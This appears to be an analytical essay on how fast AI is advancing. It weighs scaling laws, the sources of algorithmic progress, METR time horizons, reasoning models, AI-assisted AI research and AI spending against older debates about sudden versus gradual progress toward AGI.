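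When the forum LessWrong reposted Yudkowsky's essay, a reader objected in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that people can build things they don't understand, as machine learning routinely shows. The reader has been right about AI so far, since the models that now prove theorems are neural networks whose makers had no theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky could still be right that getting from here to AGI requires such a theory, but neural networks have achieved much more than his essay gave reason to expect.

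Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that researchers should rely on search and learning, has held up better. Language models learn from text, and since 2024 developers have also trained them to try out ideas at length before answering, which resembles search. But in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models depend too heavily on human writing and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them.

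### What a scaling law predicts

AI developers do have a principle of a limited kind. During training, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a 10 per cent chance would have a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.3. A scaling law relates the loss, *L*, to the computation used in training, *C*:

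*L* = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

*E* is a floor, because nobody could predict text perfectly. Researchers find *a* and *α* (alpha) by training small networks and fitting a curve to the results. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used a floor of 1.9 and measured an *α* of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

With those values, ten times as much computation cuts the part of the loss above the floor by 19 per cent. A model with a loss of 2.90 would improve to 2.71, and the probability it typically assigns to the right fragment would rise from 5.5 to 6.7 per cent. Halving the part above the floor would take about 1,700 times as much computation. In 2022 a DeepMind team found an *α* of 0.154 with different data. At that value, halving it would take 90 times as much.

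These returns diminish steeply but predictably. A company can estimate the loss of a huge network before paying for it, much as the Wrights calculated how much power they needed before they had an engine. Like the Wrights, developers began with a wrong number. A 2020 scaling law led them to make networks too large and train them on too little text. DeepMind corrected the law in 2022 and demonstrated the correction with Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion connections trained on 1.4 trillion word fragments. Using about the same computation, Chinchilla beat a network with 280 billion connections trained on 300 billion fragments.

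A scaling law therefore helps engineers tell good designs from poor ones, as a principle should. But it predicts only the loss, and nobody knows how to convert a loss into a list of abilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published some of the company's figures for how well each model predicts OpenAI's own program code.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right fragment | New ability |
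|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |

Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects further powerful abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. The blogger Zvi records in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would go with which loss. Yudkowsky's 2008 warning has held up in this respect. People can build a powerful system without understanding it, but they then have trouble predicting what it will do.

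Two models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. The physicist Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in a reply to Pachocki on 4 December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he compared models' losses with their scores on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. That 15.5-point gap is more than a year's progress for Anthropic's best models, which improved by about 14 points a year up to early 2026. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, which is less than o1. The extra ability of o1 came from further training after it had learned to predict text, and the scaling law doesn't cover that later training.

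### Where the improvement came from

Better methods have probably contributed more than bigger computers in recent years. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given performance about sixfold a year. Over four years, that rate would reduce it about 1,300-fold. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. The comparison is rough, but Kaplan also concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated. He still thinks computation may be the most important resource for AI researchers, who need it to test new methods.

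This counts against Kokotajlo's debater Shorty, who treated network size and training time as the key variables. It counts less against Sutton's position, because most of the improved methods are general and work better with more computation.

Gundlach and colleagues asked which methods mattered. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had saved less than half. The researchers also compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one fragment after another and carries a running summary forward. Combining their measurements with published estimates, they divided up the progress from 2012 to 2023:

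| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

(The gains multiply, so the shares use logarithms. A hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.)

The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The figure of 352 is an extrapolation to the much larger training runs of 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated that the transformer brought a sevenfold gain, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and accounted for only about a fifth of the total.

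If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a sudden invention can have gradual effects. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and its lead over older designs kept growing for years as companies bought more chips. Their finding would also mean that small experiments can mislead, because a design that looks ordinary in a small network, or even slightly worse than its rivals, might perform much better than them in a large one.

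Their result is less certain than it looks in the table. Their transformers had at most 29 million connections, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. If they tuned the LSTM badly, the true gap is smaller than the one they measured. They also left out the effect of better training data, which may be large. Patel and a co-author argued in September 2026 that most progress in learning to predict text now comes from data.

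In 2008 Hanson asked what evidence there was for a dense series of powerful insights into AI design. He imagined twenty of them, each making a system twice as effective, and noted that even these would improve it only by a factor of a million. AI's record since then partly supports both him and Yudkowsky. One insight produced more than eight doublings, more than Hanson had seen in AI before. But large insights have been rare, and most other changes were small.

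Small changes can still add up quickly. Since May 2024 volunteers have competed to train a language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup, in 82 steps that averaged slightly over 4 per cent each. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

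### A smooth curve with sudden abilities

The best-known measure of AI's progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent.

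GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
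| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The first five figures come from the journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). He points out that Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new, harder tasks. The change from 12 hours to 27 therefore doesn't fairly measure the pace of progress.

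Time horizons have been doubling faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that they had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Greenblatt also noted that in 2025 several companies finished training runs much larger than GPT-4's, and none produced a very large jump in capability.

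At this pace, ten years of progress, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counted, would lengthen a 27-hour horizon to about 30 million years. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine an AI suddenly getting a thousand times as much computing power. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-2. The results were dramatic, but they came over several years and several models, so people had time to anticipate them.

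The clearest change of pace came with reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 was the first available to the public. Developers train these models by giving them problems with checkable answers, letting them write out long attempts, and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of abilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent around October 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have.

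Individual abilities have changed much more suddenly than these averages. On a hard mathematics exam for American school students, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on its first attempt, and o1 solved 74 per cent. Pachocki describes a similar jump on harder problems in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began solving them one after another.

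Yudkowsky's point about forerunners applies here. Researchers had been asking language models to write out their steps since 2022, so most of the parts of a reasoning model existed well before o1. The method strengthens a model's correct attempts, so it works poorly until the original model is good enough to solve problems occasionally.

Christiano can cite the averages as evidence, and Yudkowsky can cite individual abilities. The gradual curve has so far been the better guide to when AI will be useful overall. But the smooth average gave little warning to people affected by one particular ability, such as mathematicians or banks worried about hackers.

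### AI as a tool for AI research

The curve could become much steeper if AI speeds up its own development. In 2008 Hanson responded to this idea with the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help them build better tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

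AI companies may now be using their own technology to improve it faster, which Engelbart could not do. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, and were confident that faster growth in computation had not caused it. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these guesses very little weight, partly because one person's speed is different from the company's.

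Outsiders can't check most of this. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress in the public models alone could be read as a single step up followed by a return to the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

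Christiano expected people to see early doublings like this before anything more dramatic happened. One doubling doesn't show that another will follow, because the remaining human work may be harder to hand over. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea for the text-prediction stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Some described developing ideas with Codex for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). One said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

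### Copying a reasoning model

Other companies can copy an AI breakthrough within months. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, describing the general approach but hiding the model's full reasoning and the details of its training. The finished version came out about six weeks before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on a mathematics examination, compared with 79.2 per cent for the finished o1. DeepSeek also published its method and let anyone download the model.

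The method was simple. In one experiment, DeepSeek took an ordinary language model and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, with no worked examples to imitate. The model's score on the examination rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and it learned to write longer solutions and check them. DeepSeek reported that the computing needed to turn its existing model into R1 cost $294,000.

That figure excludes the cost of training the underlying model, which was about $5.6 million in computing, and neither sum covers salaries, failed experiments or the purchase of chips. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on the output of its models. DeepSeek said it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages it collected contained some of that output.

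DeepSeek's experiments show how much easier it is to learn from a finished solution. DeepSeek gave a much smaller network the same kind of practice that had worked for its large network, R1, and the small network reached 47 per cent. It reached 72.6 per cent when it instead learned from solutions that R1 had written.

DeepSeek needed four months, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to follow the American bomb. But DeepSeek was already close behind, with a strong model and thousands of chips, and it had no equivalent of a plutonium plant to build. The comparison supports the narrow conclusion that knowing a method works, and roughly how, may be enough for rivals to catch up when the method is all they lack.

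The leading companies are still slightly ahead. In December 2026 the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Downloadable models are some months behind the best public ones, and further behind those that companies keep to themselves. Even a short lag matters at the current pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company six months behind has models that can handle tasks only about a third as long.

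### AI has cost more than the bomb or the Moon landings

In a 2009 study for the US Congress, the policy analyst Deborah Stine estimated that the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars and the Apollo programme $98 billion. Each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

| Project | Cost in 2025 dollars | Share of US GDP in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, total | About $33 billion | 0.4% at its peak |
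| Apollo, total | About $150 billion | 0.4% at its peak |
| Capital spending by four technology companies, 2025 alone | About $400 billion | 1.3% |

(Wellerstein's figure for the Manhattan Project would be about $42 billion in 2025 dollars. The difference comes from how each author adjusted for inflation.)

The four companies are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and they spent most of this money on data centres for AI. At the start of 2026 they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year. The comparison overstates the cost of the search for AGI, because much of the equipment serves customers and some of it is outside the United States. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than training the models it released. That is roughly half the Manhattan Project's average annual cost in today's money.

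Measured by cost, AGI is already harder than the atomic bomb, since several companies have together spent more on research than the Manhattan Project did and none has finished. But AI companies sell every intermediate model, so they can keep funding their research for much longer than a government could fund a weapon that didn't work yet. The spending is also weak evidence of how much AGI has to cost. If Byrnes is right that a different algorithm would run on a gaming graphics card, most of this money is being spent on the wrong kind of system.

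### Strong in mathematics, weaker in messy work

The Riemann hypothesis was one of several famous problems solved in late 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company describes the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that AI had proved a conjecture he helped pose about the limits of quantum computers.

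On December 2 Anthropic posted a paper by Claude on the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that the paper is five pages long and answers the question with a counterexample. The problem is a better example than the Riemann hypothesis of Byrnes's view that a short answer can be extremely hard to find.

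All these problems have answers that a computer can check. The models are much less impressive in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers giving them different tasks. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

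These results suggest a horizon of around three hours for OpenAI's own work, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tests. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also growing, because the length of real tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's tests implied.

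METR gives several reasons for such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so they resemble what a new employee, rather than an experienced one, could do in the stated time. Real jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that METR measured human times on a small, unrepresentative group. That could shift every horizon up or down, but it is harder to see how it would create steady exponential growth.

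The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50 per cent success standard because employers want software that nearly always works. He also doubts that a model which can do a 16-hour programming task could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR partly addresses the reliability objection by also measuring horizons at 80 per cent success, which are shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

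AI is weaker still at physical work. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of the forces in people's fingers when they fold a shirt. Robots also practise slowly, and their mistakes can break things. A machine with clumsy hands could still be AGI, but slow learning in the physical world may be a sign of a more general weakness.

### Does AGI need a new method?

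Many people think continual learning is what AI still needs to reach AGI, since a released model doesn't get better at a job over several months as an employee does. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated whether today's methods can fix this. Some cited Byrnes's argument that a system trained to imitate people can't become a true continual learner, because a system has to be designed to learn continually from the start.

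Another reader replied that developers stopped relying on imitation alone some time ago, because reasoning models also learn from their own successes. This reader suspected the obstacle is mostly practical. A company that releases a new model every few months has little reason to build one that learns slowly on the job, especially if each customer's copy would have to start again after every upgrade. If the usual methods stopped working, companies would have much more reason to try.

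That seems plausible, but it is a guess about unfinished research. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are stronger evidence that no new method is needed, at least where a computer can check the answers. The best evidence for a new method is that models have improved more slowly where nobody can check their answers, and that people still supplied most of the central ideas for OpenAI's latest models. The company's researchers say that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

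The debate also bears on how suddenly AGI might arrive. One reader of Astral Codex Ten considered a machine that learns continually but 100 times more slowly than a person. Someone would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 to 10, so hardly anyone would use it. If the reader is right, continual learning could improve for years without much effect and then become useful quite quickly. But another reader argued that even static models could automate so much office work that the largest changes would come before then.

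A new method might also arrive quickly. Reasoning models were a new method in 2024, and companies found and copied them while the older approach was still improving. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a burst of fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. He bases this on one precedent, and AI research experiments take longer to check than proofs. But such advances would make the need for a new idea a much smaller obstacle.

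### The unknown distance

None of these measurements shows how far away AGI is, because no particular time horizon defines it. At the current rate, the best public models would go from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take about 43 months. But nobody knows whether a machine that could do a year of well-defined programming could also do virtually every other cognitive task. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so the kinds with the shortest horizons could be many doublings behind.

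Loss has the same problem. It can't fall below the true unpredictability of the text, and OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. As models approach it, small reductions in loss may bring larger gains in ability, so even a loss curve that seems to be flattening would be hard to interpret.

Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares AI to the computer-animated films its author watched at an annual conference in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's films looked astonishingly real until the next year's films, with moving hair or better shadows, made them look like cartoons. The author was sure that AI in 2025 lacked something, but found it increasingly hard to say what. People may be able to name what today's models lack only after a later model has it.
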